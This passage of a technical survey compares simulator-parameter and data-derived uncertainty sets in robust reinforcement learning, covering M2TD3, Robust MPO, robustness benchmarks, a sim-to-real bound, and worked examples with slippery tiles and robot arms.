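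Tanabe and colleagues tested these additions on a pendulum task with an uncertain pole mass. The worst-case score was 577 with one guess, 822 with five and 907 with ten. Removing the rule that replaces rarely selected guesses lowered the five-guess score to 541. The standard errors of these scores were about 90 to 145. The gain from one guess to ten just reaches twice its standard error, but the gain from one to five and the drop from removing the rule do not.

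### Worst-case results on 19 tasks

The main experiments used 19 tasks built on six robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Each task varies one to three masses or friction values, often very widely. For example, the mass of the pendulum's pole ranges from 1 to 31, with a default of 4.9. The hopper's torso has a default mass of 3.53, but its range ends at 3.0, so two of the sets exclude the standard simulator.

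For each method, Tanabe and colleagues trained ten policies and ran each policy 30 times at every point of a grid with ten values per parameter and up to 1,000 points in total. The worst-case score is the lowest average return on the grid. All the test settings lie in the training range, so containment is guaranteed and the scores measure only how well each method solves its training problem.

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks. Domain randomisation had the higher average score on 13. The table gives scores for six of the tasks and includes ordinary TD3 trained at the default setting.

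| Task and parameters varied | TD3, worst | Domain randomisation, worst | M2TD3, worst | Domain randomisation, average | M2TD3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, torso and one leg mass | 1,590 | 1,640 | 4,130 | 6,320 | 5,440 |
| Pendulum, pole mass | 24 | 318 | 822 | 932 | 966 |
| Walker, friction | 680 | 2,190 | 2,830 | 3,590 | 3,700 |
| Half-cheetah, friction and two masses | −610 | 1,090 | 930 | 5,540 | 3,790 |
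| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 3 | 400 | 528 | 621 | 2,570 | 2,680 |
| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 2 | 2,840 | 3,420 | 2,880 | 3,440 | 2,960 |

On the pendulum task, domain randomisation produced a policy that did well for most pole masses but failed for the lightest ones. M2TD3 removed most of this failure without lowering the average score. On the half-cheetah, robust training lowered the average score by about a third and did not improve the worst-case score.

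An exact solution of the robust problem would have a worst-case return at least as high as that of domain randomisation, so those losses are failures of optimisation. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when performance varies little over $\Omega$, raising the average also raises the minimum, and maximising the average gives the better policy because it is easier. A softer version of M2TD3, which weights the five guesses by how often each is the worst, had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation on 15 tasks.

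The two hopper rows show how much the worst-case score can depend on where a parameter's range ends. Cutting the highest friction from 3 to 2 raised M2TD3's worst-case score from 621 to 2,880, and ordinary TD3 then did almost as well without any robust training. Adding parameters can also change the score substantially. If a new parameter's range includes its default, the new set contains the old one, so the best achievable worst-case score cannot rise. When Tanabe and colleagues added a second leg mass to the ant task in the table, M2TD3's score fell from 4,130 to 100.

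They also compared M3DDPG, whose critic assumes that the setting can change at every step, with a version of M2TD3 that assumes a fixed setting. Both used DDPG as the underlying algorithm. The M2TD3 version had the higher worst-case score on 17 of the 19 tasks. The tests kept the setting fixed, so M3DDPG could not benefit from preparing for changes at every step.

### Benchmarks since 2024

Researchers had mostly tested robust algorithms on tasks they chose themselves. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) turned Tanabe and colleagues' parameter ranges into a public benchmark and added sets in which an adversary pushes parts of the robot with limited forces. It compared five methods on five robots with three uncertain parameters each, using ten training runs per method. Scores are scaled so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

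| Method | Worst case | Average over settings |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The ranking agrees with the earlier experiments, but the scores behind the averages differ widely between robots. Domain randomisation's worst-case score was 0.06 on the ant and 1.07 on the half-cheetah. The spread between runs was often larger than the differences between methods. On a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, for example, M2TD3 scored 1.0 with a spread of 3.3.

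NR-MDP trains against an adversary that alters the robot's actions, while the benchmark tests changes in mass and friction. Its policies did worse than ordinary ones on the benchmark, which is consistent with Queeney and colleagues' result for training on the wrong parameter. A policy trained to be robust over one uncertainty set can do no better than an ordinary policy, or even worse, over a different set.

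Zouitine and colleagues warn that, because the parameter sets are not rectangular, an adversary free to change the setting at every step may lead to a different policy from the one that solves the original problem. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) uses the same ranges to study an intermediate case, in which the setting may drift during an episode but only by a limited amount per step. The reported tests use a limit of 0.001. If each range has length one, a parameter drifting at this rate needs 1,000 steps, a full episode, to cross its range.

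*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) replaces the simultaneous game with a sequence of ordinary learning problems, each with fixed settings. Its algorithm, IWOCS, uses a separate search over $\Omega$ to find bad settings. It performed poorly on the ant. The paper conjectures that this is because the ranges include near-zero mass and friction, which make the ant's movement chaotic and the search very noisy. If that is right, part of the benchmark's difficulty comes from settings that no real robot would have.

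*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than sixty tasks and four kinds of disturbance: to the observed state, the reward, the action and the environment. It reports significant deficiencies in every standard and robust algorithm tested. Varying simulator parameters disturbs only the environment, so a policy trained with varied mass and friction has no particular protection against a faulty sensor.

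### A bound on the simulation-to-reality gap

For one class of systems, there is a theorem about how much a policy trained only in simulators can lose in reality. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, study linear systems with Gaussian noise. The hidden state $x$, the action $u$ and the observation $y$ follow

$$x_{h+1}=Ax_h+Bu_h+w_h,\qquad y_h=Cx_h+z_h,$$

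where $w_h$ and $z_h$ are random noise. Each simulator is one choice $\Theta=(A,B,C)$ of the matrices, and $\mathscr E$ is the class of simulators. The aim is to keep a total cost $V^\pi(\Theta)$ low over $H$ steps. The key assumption is again containment: the real system $\Theta^*$ belongs to $\mathscr E$, though the learner does not know which member it is.

The gap is the extra cost of the trained policy compared with the best policy for the real system, $V^\pi(\Theta^*)-V^*(\Theta^*)$. Hu and colleagues analyse the policy that minimises the largest gap over the class:

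$$\pi_{\mathrm{RT}}=\arg\min_\pi\ \max_{\Theta\in\mathscr E}\ \big[V^\pi(\Theta)-V^*(\Theta)\big].$$

This objective differs from the worst-case return used elsewhere because it measures the gap between a policy's return and the best achievable return in the same setting. For example, if the best achievable returns are 2 on a very slippery floor and 10 on a normal floor, a policy that earns 2 and 5 respectively has gaps of 0 and 5. Minimizing the largest gap focuses training on the normal floor, whereas maximizing worst-case return focuses it on the slippery floor, where the policy cannot improve. An extremely hard setting at the edge of a range therefore distorts training less under this objective.

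Under further conditions on stability and on what the observations reveal, the theorem states that

$$V^{\pi_{\mathrm{RT}}}(\Theta^*)-V^*(\Theta^*)\ \le\ \tilde O\big(\sqrt{\delta_{\mathscr E}\,H}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The number $\delta_{\mathscr E}$ measures the complexity of the simulator class. It is a product of three factors: roughly, how many observations it can take to tell the simulators' predictions apart, the logarithm of the number of simulators needed to approximate the whole class, and the squared size of the largest prediction. It is at most polynomial in the numbers of state, action and observation variables, and grows only logarithmically with $H$. A task 100 times as long thus has a bound about ten times as large, and the bound on the loss per step is a tenth of what it was. Hu and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid growth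 of order $\sqrt H$ for every class.

The proof requires policies with memory, because a learning algorithm that starts without knowing $\Theta^*$ and improves as it acts is a policy that uses the whole history. Since $\pi_{\mathrm{RT}}$ has the smallest worst-case gap of all such policies, its worst-case gap cannot exceed that of any learning algorithm, and Hu and colleagues construct one with a loss of order $\sqrt{\delta_{\mathscr E}H}$. The worst case over $\mathscr E$ bounds the gap in the real system only if $\mathscr E$ contains that system.

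One theorem for domain randomisation requires randomly drawn simulator settings to have at least a fixed probability of being very close to the real one. This is hard to satisfy when the parameters are continuous. If three parameters are drawn uniformly, the chance that every one falls within 5% of its range on either side of its true value is one in 1,000. With ten parameters, it is one in ten billion.

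The bound does not extend to the MuJoCo results. Robots that walk or hop make and break contact with the ground, so their dynamics are far from linear. M2TD3's actor takes only the current state as input, so it cannot estimate the robot's mass from earlier movements. Hu and colleagues also assume an exact solution of the min–max problem, which gradient methods fail to reach even on some of the simpler tasks.

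## An experiment that swapped one kind of set for the other

RRPI takes its uncertainty set from learned models, and M2TD3 takes its set from simulator parameters. The two methods also differ in their learning algorithms, tasks and tests, so their scores cannot show which kind of set works better. A direct comparison has to change only the set. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) ran one in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, as part of a series of checks on an algorithm called Robust MPO. The experiment is not in their June 2019 preprint, but they added it for the version published in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

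### Robust MPO

Maximum a-posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) alternates between two steps. The evaluation step trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The improvement step takes a batch of stored states, draws 15 actions from the current policy for each state, weights them in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$, and trains the policy to make the heavily weighted actions more likely. A smaller $\eta$ puts more of the weight on the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$.

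Robust MPO changes only the evaluation step, in the way that Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues later reused for their safety constraints. The agent acts in the nominal simulator, three simulator settings supply the possible next states, and the network learns to predict

$$r+\gamma\,\min_{i=1,2,3}\,Q(s'_i,a'_i),$$

where $s'_i$ is the next state under setting $i$ and $a'_i$ is an action that the policy chooses there. If the three next states are worth 9.0, 8.8 and 8.5, the update uses 8.5. A soft-robust version uses their average, about 8.8.

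This algorithm uses the uncertainty set only to get the three next states. Anything that predicts a next state from a state and an action can therefore replace a simulator setting, which made the later swap possible.

*Learning Robust Options* (2018) had already used this scheme. Its agent acted with a 0.5-metre pole and learned from the worst of five pole lengths sampled between 0.5 and 5 metres.

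### Tests outside the set

Mankowitz and colleagues trained policies on nine simulated control tasks, with five runs of 30,000 episodes each, and on a simulated robotic hand that turns a cube. They chose the three training values by hand and tested each policy at three other values. The table lists some of these values.

| Task | Parameter | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole balance | Pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
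| Pendulum swing-up | Ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Walker | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
| Cheetah | Torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
| Robotic hand | Half-width of the cube (m) | 0.025, 0.022, 0.02 | 0.021, 0.018, 0.015 |

Over the nine control tasks, 24 of the 27 test values lie outside the range of the training values, and the other three fall between training values. No test kernel belonged to the uncertainty set, so the robust objective gave no guarantee for these tests. Robust MPO nevertheless did better than ordinary MPO on all nine tasks and on the hand. On one walking task it learned to drag a leg, while ordinary MPO learned a regular gait. The soft-robust version did better than ordinary MPO on every control task except the cheetah, where the training values lengthen the torso and the test values shorten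 it.

Each robust update uses three next states, while ordinary MPO uses one, so Mankowitz and colleagues also trained ordinary MPO on three times as many episodes. The extra episodes did not improve its scores, and sometimes lowered them because it overfitted to the nominal simulator.

Part of the advantage came from the choice of nominal model. The main tests always used the smallest training value, which is usually far from the test values. When Mankowitz and colleagues instead used the middle or largest pole length in cartpole balance, ordinary MPO did about as well as Robust MPO. On the pendulum, Robust MPO still did clearly better with the middle value.

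### How far the set has to reach

Mankowitz and colleagues next varied the uncertainty set itself. For the pendulum, they changed the third training value from 1.4 to 1.2, 1.3 or 2.0 and kept the test values at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. Performance improved as the third value approached the test values. Their text gives these values as arm lengths in metres, but their list of settings gives them as ball masses in kilograms.

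For cartpole balance, Mankowitz and colleagues set the third pole length to 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 metres and tested at 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 metres. The policy was close to optimal when the third length was near the test lengths. At 3.5 metres it did worse, though still much better than ordinary MPO. They suggest that it had learned to cope with pole lengths far from those in the test.

With a third length of 2.5 or 3.5 metres, the training values span all the test lengths, so the drop at 3.5 comes from making the set too wide. Avoiding it requires some idea of the pole lengths at deployment. Mankowitz and colleagues knew these lengths because they chose the test values themselves, and they note that researchers commonly choose both training and test values by hand.

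### The comparison with domain randomisation

Robust MPO trains on more varied physics than ordinary MPO, so its advantage might come from that variety rather than from optimising for the worst case. To check this, Mankowitz and colleagues trained MPO with domain randomisation on the same three values as Robust MPO. Robust MPO did clearly better on both cartpole balance and the pendulum. They then increased the number of domain randomisation settings on the pendulum to 100, which improved performance, but not beyond that of Robust MPO with three.

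Mankowitz and colleagues explain the result by how each method treats errors. Domain randomisation computes a prediction error for each simulator and averages them, whereas Robust MPO searches for the most harmful next state at every update. This accounts for the difference between an average and a minimum, but not for their preprint's finding that the soft-robust version, which also takes an average, did much better than domain randomisation on the same three settings.

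They argue that averaging the next-state values leads to different updates from averaging the errors. For the same state and action, however, the two updates are equal. If the three targets are $y_1,y_2,y_3$ with mean $\bar y$, then

$$\frac{d}{dQ}\,\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}(y_i-Q)^2=-2(\bar y-Q)=\frac{d}{dQ}\,(\bar y-Q)^2.$$

The difference therefore probably comes from the states and actions in the training data. In the preprint's version of domain randomisation, three copies of the agent each acted in a different simulator, while the soft-robust agent acted only in the nominal one. The two methods thus differed in how they collected data as well as in how they used it.

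The test with 100 settings covers a single task. Tanabe and colleagues' comparison on 19 tasks gives a more mixed picture.

### Replacing simulator settings with learned models

Queeney and colleagues point out that these methods assume a simulator with adjustable parameters. Mankowitz and colleagues asked whether recorded data could replace varied simulator settings. They had in mind a factory where several robots do the same job, or a plant with several cooling units. Wear, calibration errors and small manufacturing differences give each machine slightly different dynamics. If data from each machine are recorded separately, one can train a transition model for each machine and use these models together as the uncertainty set.

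They imitated this situation in simulation in five steps:

1. Choose three versions of the system. For cartpole swing-up, the poles were 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 metres long. For the pendulum, the balls weighed 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 kilograms.
2. Record transitions from each version separately.
3. Train one transition model on each set of records, using batches that ranged from 100 to one million transitions.
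4. Run Robust MPO in the nominal simulator as before, but let the three learned models supply the next states $s'_i$.
5. Test the policies on poles of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 metres and on balls of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 kilograms.

They called this variant Data-Driven Robust MPO. Its set differs from an ensemble trained on one dataset, such as RRPI's, because each model describes a different system. With more data, the three models more closely reflect the real differences between the systems, so the spread of the set does not vanish.

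With small batches, the models were too inaccurate and the policies did badly. As the batches grew, the data-driven variant overtook Robust MPO with the exact simulator settings, and its lead was clearest under large perturbations. With still larger batches, the two performed alike. Mankowitz and colleagues show these results only in plots, so it is hard to state the size of the lead.

The two versions of the algorithm are expected to match at the largest batch sizes. A perfect model of the 1.4-metre cartpole gives the same next state as a simulator set to 1.4 metres, so with unlimited data both versions train on the same set. The match confirms that the models learned the dynamics well. All the evidence for learned sets comes from the middle range of batch sizes.

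### Why imperfect models might help

Mankowitz and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the middle range. An accurate but imperfect model predicts a next state close to the right one, so the minimum selects harmful next states in a small region around the nominal next state. The policy then learns to withstand more than the three listed settings.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose the three next states are worth 9.0, 8.8 and 8.5, and each model's error raises or lowers its value by 0.5, independently and with equal probability. The lowest of the three is then 8.0 half the time, 8.3 a quarter of the time, and 8.5 or 9.0 an eighth of the time each. Its average is 8.26, below the exact minimum of 8.5. Errors that would cancel out in an average therefore lower the expected minimum and make the update more pessimistic, much as a small radius around each simulator setting would. As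 the errors shrink, the average minimum returns to 8.5. Very large errors would hide the real differences between actions, which fits the failure with small batches.

However, a trained model's errors are not independent. It makes the same error every time it meets the same state and action, and its errors in neighbouring states are probably similar. These errors may push the policy towards the test conditions or away from them. Adding random noise of the same size to the exact simulator's next states could separate these possibilities. If the noise gave the same lead, the learned models would have contributed only the effect of random noise. Mankowitz and colleagues report no such test.

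The pendulum result also has a simpler possible explanation. The simulator set in this experiment stopped at 1.2 kilograms, while the main experiments used 1.4, and the tests began at 1.5. In the earlier check, performance improved as the third value moved from 1.2 towards the test values. The exact settings were therefore a weak baseline, and a wider simulator set might have removed the data-driven variant's lead. This explanation works less well for the cartpole, where two of the three test lengths fell within the training range.

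### The limits of the swap

The pendulum's state is only an angle and a speed, and the cartpole's is only four numbers, so a million transitions can cover most of the situations the agent will meet. The four-legged robot in Singh's study has 45 state variables, so a million transitions would cover its states far more thinly. Collecting that many would also take about 14 hours per machine at 20 steps per second, the rate in the robotic-hand task.

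Mankowitz and colleagues also varied the pole length both when they produced the records and when they ran the tests. Records from three identical cartpoles would have produced three nearly identical models and almost no protection against a longer pole. Real machines might differ in ways that the simulator cannot represent, such as play in a gearbox, and a set learned from their records could then have an advantage. The experiment had no such differences, since the same simulator produced the records, the competing set and the tests.

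Training still depended on a simulator throughout, so the result does not show that records alone are enough to train a robust policy. The agent moved through the nominal simulator's states and received its rewards there, and the learned models only predicted one step ahead. Their errors therefore could not build up over an episode, as they can when a policy trains on long trajectories from a learned model.

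The experiment therefore compares exact and approximate versions of the same three kernels. It measures how accurate the models must be, but provides little evidence on whether recorded data or simulator parameters give the broader or better-placed set.

### A later comparison with more than one change

No later study appears to have repeated the swap within a single algorithm. Research on learned models has largely developed separately. Lin and colleagues, for example, compared RRPI with other methods that learn from fixed datasets. The closest later test is in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025), which compares its algorithm, AD-RRL, with M2TD3 and domain randomisation. AD-RRL learns from a simulator with fixed physics.

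AD-RRL uses a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a whole trajectory remains. At each stage, the algorithm also shifts the states in the direction that lowers the predicted return. The policy trains on the resulting bad trajectories, then collects new data in the fixed environment to improve the model. The aim is to maximise the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories. This average equals

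$$\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb E_{\tau}\big[\xi(\tau)Z(\tau)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\xi(\tau)\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \mathbb E_\tau[\xi(\tau)]=1,$$

where $Z(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ and $\xi$ changes the trajectories' probabilities. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can make a bad trajectory at most ten times as likely, and it cannot create one that has no probability under the model.

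In a simulator without random forces, an adversary using a perfect model could therefore choose only less favourable starting states and actions, and could not change the dynamics. Any protection against changed dynamics has to come from the model's noise and errors, as in the data-driven variant of Robust MPO.

Foffano and colleagues changed masses, friction and gravity after training. AD-RRL mostly did better than M2TD3 and domain randomisation, although its return fell under extreme changes in some tasks. They suspect this happened because the model rarely generates trajectories that would be implausible under the original physics. The next table gives returns in the unchanged simulator. PolyGRAD is the same kind of diffusion-based learner without the adversary, and their version of domain randomisation uses PPO, a standard algorithm.

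| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 |
| Domain randomisation | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 |

PolyGRAD has no robust objective, yet it scored higher than M2TD3 and domain randomisation on all three robots under the original physics, so much of AD-RRL's lead over them may come from its learning algorithm. M2TD3's score of 362 on the unchanged hopper also suggests poor training or an unsuitable parameter range, since Tanabe and colleagues' M2TD3 policies averaged 2,680 and 2,960 over their two ranges of hopper friction. These problems affect the comparison between AD-RRL and PolyGRAD less. On the hopper, PolyGRAD scored slightly higher than AD-RRL under the original physics but lost more when the physics changed. This supports training on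 bad trajectories, but it does not show whether the set should come from data or from simulator parameters.

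## Which dynamics each kind of set contains and misses

Mankowitz and colleagues ran their whole comparison in one simulator, so they could not test what happens when the real system has physics the simulator lacks, or when the system changes after the recording ends. A small example with known probabilities covers both cases.

### Two slippery tiles

A robot must cross tile A and then tile B. It slips with probability $p_A$ on A and $p_B$ on B, and one slip ends the attempt, so it succeeds with probability

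$$(1-p_A)(1-p_B).$$

The true slip probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5, which gives a success probability of 0.40.

Suppose the simulator has a single friction parameter, so both tiles always have the same slip probability, and the builder lets that probability range from 0.1 to 0.3. The worst case is 0.3, which gives a guaranteed success probability of $0.7^2=0.49$. This guarantee is false, and widening the range would not add the true dynamics to the set, because every member has $p_A=p_B$.

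Now suppose the engineers instead record a fixed number of passes over each tile. They see 20 slips in 100 passes on A and 1 slip in 4 passes on B. Planning on these frequencies alone would predict a success probability of $0.8\times0.75=0.60$, which is even further from the truth. For a joint confidence of 95%, each tile's interval may fail with probability 2.5%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the radius

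$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2n}}$$

for $n$ passes. This is 0.148 for A and 0.740 for B, so the intervals are about $[0.05, 0.35]$ and $[0, 0.99]$. Both contain the true value, and the guarantee is sound, but it is only about 0.006. Almost all of the loss comes from B. If the engineers knew $p_B$ exactly, the guarantee would be 0.33, whereas exact knowledge of $p_A$ would raise it only to 0.008.

With 200 slips in 400 passes on B, the interval for B narrows to about $[0.43, 0.57]$ and the guarantee rises to about 0.28.

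### Change after the recording ends

If tile A then wears smooth and its slip probability rises to 0.6, the real success probability falls to $0.4\times0.5=0.20$. The interval for A's slip probability still ends at 0.35, so the data-derived set no longer contains the true dynamics, and its guarantee of 0.28 is false.

More of the old records would make this worse. With 10,000 passes over the original tile, the interval for A would shrink to about $[0.19, 0.21]$ and the guarantee would rise to 0.33. Pooling old and new records has the same weakness here as in Derman and colleagues' method. With 100 passes from before the change and 100 from after, the engineers can expect an interval of about $[0.30, 0.50]$, which contains neither the old value nor the new one. The 100 newest passes alone would give an interval of about $[0.45, 0.75]$ and a sound guarantee of 0.11, but the engineers would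 have to know which records to discard.

A simulator range from 0.1 to 0.7 gives a guarantee of $0.3^2=0.09$, which is valid after the change. The set does not contain the true dynamics, because it assigns both tiles the same slip probability and the true values are 0.6 and 0.5. The bound holds because a higher slip probability on either tile always lowers the chance of success. Any range that extends above both true values is therefore safe, though here a range that reaches only 0.56 is enough. This is another example of Petrik and Russell's point that a bound can be safe even if the set does not contain the truth.

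Robot builders use the same effect. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey, describes choosing parameter ranges from real recordings so that they compensate for effects missing from the simulator.

A valid guarantee can still lead to a poor decision. Suppose the robot can also take a detour that succeeds with probability 0.25. A robust policy crosses the tiles only if the guaranteed probability of crossing successfully is above 0.25.

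| Set | True slip probabilities on A and B | Guaranteed success | Real success | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 | Tiles, the better route |
| Simulator, 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.40 | Detour, the worse route |
| Data, 4 passes on B | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.40 | Detour, the worse route |
| Data, 400 passes on B | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.40 | Tiles, the better route |
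| Data, 400 passes on B | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Tiles, the worse route |
| Simulator, 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.20 | Detour, the better route |

The narrow simulator range gives a false guarantee and the right route, while the small dataset gives a sound guarantee and the wrong one.

In larger problems too, a data-derived set with a suitable radius contains the system that produced the records, including physics that nobody thought to model. However, it is larger than necessary where records are few, and it does not reflect later changes to the system. A simulator-based set can include conditions that nobody has recorded, but only those produced by varying the parameters its builder chose.

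### Separate worst cases for separate states

In the tile example, requiring the adversary to use the same slip probability on both tiles makes no difference. The highest probability is worst for the agent on both, so the adversary would choose it for each tile anyway. The requirement does make a difference when a setting that helps the agent in one state hurts it in another.

Suppose the robot carries a load, tile A slopes up and tile B slopes down. Moving the load forward helps on A and hurts on B. The robot succeeds with probability $m$ on A and $1-m$ on B, where $m$ depends on the load's position and lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the load stays in one position for the whole crossing, the success probability is $m(1-m)$, which is at least 0.21. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose $m$ separately for each tile, so it can use $m=0.3$ on A and $m=0.7$ on B, and the worst case falls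 to $0.3\times0.3=0.09$. On a route of ten tiles that alternate between the two slopes, the rectangular worst case would be about 69 times lower than the worst case with a fixed load position.

The lower figure, 0.09, is too cautious if the crew has strapped the load down, because the correct worst case is then 0.21. If the load can slide between the tiles, 0.09 is correct and a guarantee of 0.21 would be false.

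Grand-Clément makes this connection precise for any compact uncertainty set. He lets an adversary choose new transition probabilities at every step. If the adversary chooses after seeing the current state and action, the worst-case return of a policy without memory equals the worst case over fixed kernels in the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the original set. If it sees the state but not yet the action, the same holds for the smallest s-rectangular set. If it must choose before seeing the current state, it is generally weaker.

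The order matters when chance decides where the robot will be. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot crosses only A or only B. If the load's position is fixed before the toss, the success probability is $0.5m+0.5(1-m)=0.5$, whatever the position. If the load can move after the toss, the worst-case success probability is 0.3.

Enlarging the set can also change which policy is best. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a parameter $p$ between 0 and 1 affects two states, and the system is equally likely to start in either. In one state the better action is worth $1-p$. In the other, a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble is worth $2p-1$. A policy that gambles half the time earns

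$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every value of $p$, because what it loses in one state it gains in the other. In the rectangular extension, the adversary uses $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second. The gamble then only ever loses, so the best policy avoids it, and the worst-case return drops to 0.

*Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) models a vehicle whose steering sensitivity and drag are known only to within intervals. Each steering command changes the heading in proportion to the sensitivity. Suppose the sensitivity lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the vehicle steers 30 degrees left and then 30 degrees right. Apart from random noise, any fixed sensitivity returns it to its original heading. An adversary who can change the sensitivity between the two commands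 can turn the vehicle 27 degrees left and then 33 degrees right, leaving a 6-degree error that no fixed sensitivity would produce.

Badings and Abate accept this extra caution because modeling the sensitivity as fixed but unknown would make the problem much harder to solve. The sensitivity would then be a part of the state that the vehicle cannot observe, and a good policy would have to infer it from how the vehicle responded to earlier commands. In their model, the adversary picks values independently at each step, so the policy needs only the current state and the time.

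Making a simulator-based set rectangular does not add transition probabilities that no setting of the simulator produces. In the load example, the enlarged set contains new combinations of rows, but each row still comes from some setting of the simulator. Similarly, if a tile's true success probability is 0.2, it lies outside the range of 0.3 to 0.7 even when the adversary can choose each tile's probability separately.

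### Effects that no setting reproduces

A parameter changes the dynamics in a way that the simulator's equations fix in advance. For a robot of mass $m$ that a motor pushes with force $F$, the acceleration $a$ satisfies $ma=F$. If the nominal mass is $\bar m$, this is the same as

$$\bar m\,a=F-(m-\bar m)\,a.$$

A heavier robot behaves like the nominal robot with an extra force that opposes acceleration and is zero when the acceleration is zero. No value of the mass can reproduce a springy joint, because the motor must keep pushing to hold such a joint away from its rest position.

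Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, apply the same rearrangement to a walking robot with many joints. They collect everything that a parameter setting $\omega$ changes, such as masses, friction and motor behaviour, into one term:

$$\text{nominal dynamics}=\tau_{\text{input}}+\tau_\omega(s),$$

where $\tau_{\text{input}}$ is the torque that the policy commands and $\tau_\omega(s)$ is an extra torque that depends on the state. Each setting gives one function $\tau_\omega$. A policy trained over these settings should transfer if the difference between the simulator and the real robot is one of the functions. This is the containment condition expressed in torques.

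A simulator-based set can miss the real dynamics for two reasons. Some simulators do not let users change a relevant parameter, such as the softness of contacts, during training. Others have no term for the effect in their equations. Simplified motor models, for example, leave out gears whose response depends on their previous movement and motors whose torque varies with shaft angle. *World Translation* (2026) similarly argues that domain randomisation and fitting a simulator's parameters to data give up either some of the policy's performance or the ability to model phenomena outside a predefined structure.

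A data-derived set can be built without a list of parameters. If a loose gear makes the robot slip more often on tile B, the recorded transition counts include those slips even if nobody knows about the gear. But the counts only give an average over conditions that the state leaves out.

Suppose B has a slip probability of 0.2 on dry days and 0.8 on wet days, and the engineers made half of their 400 passes in each. The observed frequency is about 0.5, with an interval of about $[0.43, 0.57]$, which contains neither 0.2 nor 0.8. On a wet day, with A's slip probability back at its original 0.2, the real success probability is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, below the guarantee of 0.28. More passes with the same mixture of weather would narrow the interval around 0.5. Adding the weather to the state would solve the problem, but a robot without a moisture sensor has to infer the weather. *World Translation*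 notes that most learned dynamics models assume that the history of observations reveals such hidden factors.

### A robot arm that reached, pushed and slid

Experiments on real robots show how often these omissions matter. Most of them use domain randomisation, which optimises average performance across the training environments, so their failures may come from the averaging as well as from missing dynamics. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim of domain randomisation as varying the training environments enough for the real world to fall among them, which is also the aim of a simulator-based set.

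In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) ran an early systematic test with a seven-jointed robot arm. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a block to a target, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target. The simulator had 31 to 67 parameters to randomise, depending on the task. They chose initial ranges by educated guess, then ran a simple hand-written policy on the real arm and in simulation and adjusted the ranges until the two sets of movements varied by similar amounts. After training, they allowed up to two further adjustments.

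They compared this with random force injection, which keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and adds a random force to each moving part at every step. Random force injection requires choosing only 7 to 13 ranges. The table gives the success rates of policies that act only on the current observation.

| Variation in training | Reaching, simulated / real | Pushing, simulated / real | Sliding, simulated / real |
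|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 / 0.19 | 1.00 / 0.19 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulator parameters | 0.99 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.00 |
| Random forces | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.14 |

Varying the parameters clearly helped with reaching, but more than a third of real attempts still failed, compared with about one in a hundred simulated ones. For pushing and sliding, the policies failed about half the time even in their own randomised simulators. Their real failures therefore partly reflect the difficulty of learning over so many settings, and do not prove that the real arm lay outside the set.

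The samples were also small. Each success rate for reaching and pushing comes from 21 real attempts, and each rate for sliding comes from seven, so the 0.14 is a single success. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than the other methods and took hours to tune, while tuning the parameter ranges took days.

Random forces may do well because they depend less on the simulator's equations. A new force at each step can push the next state in any direction the arm can move, regardless of what happened in the previous state. In this respect, the method is more like a rectangular ball around the nominal kernel than a set of parameter values.

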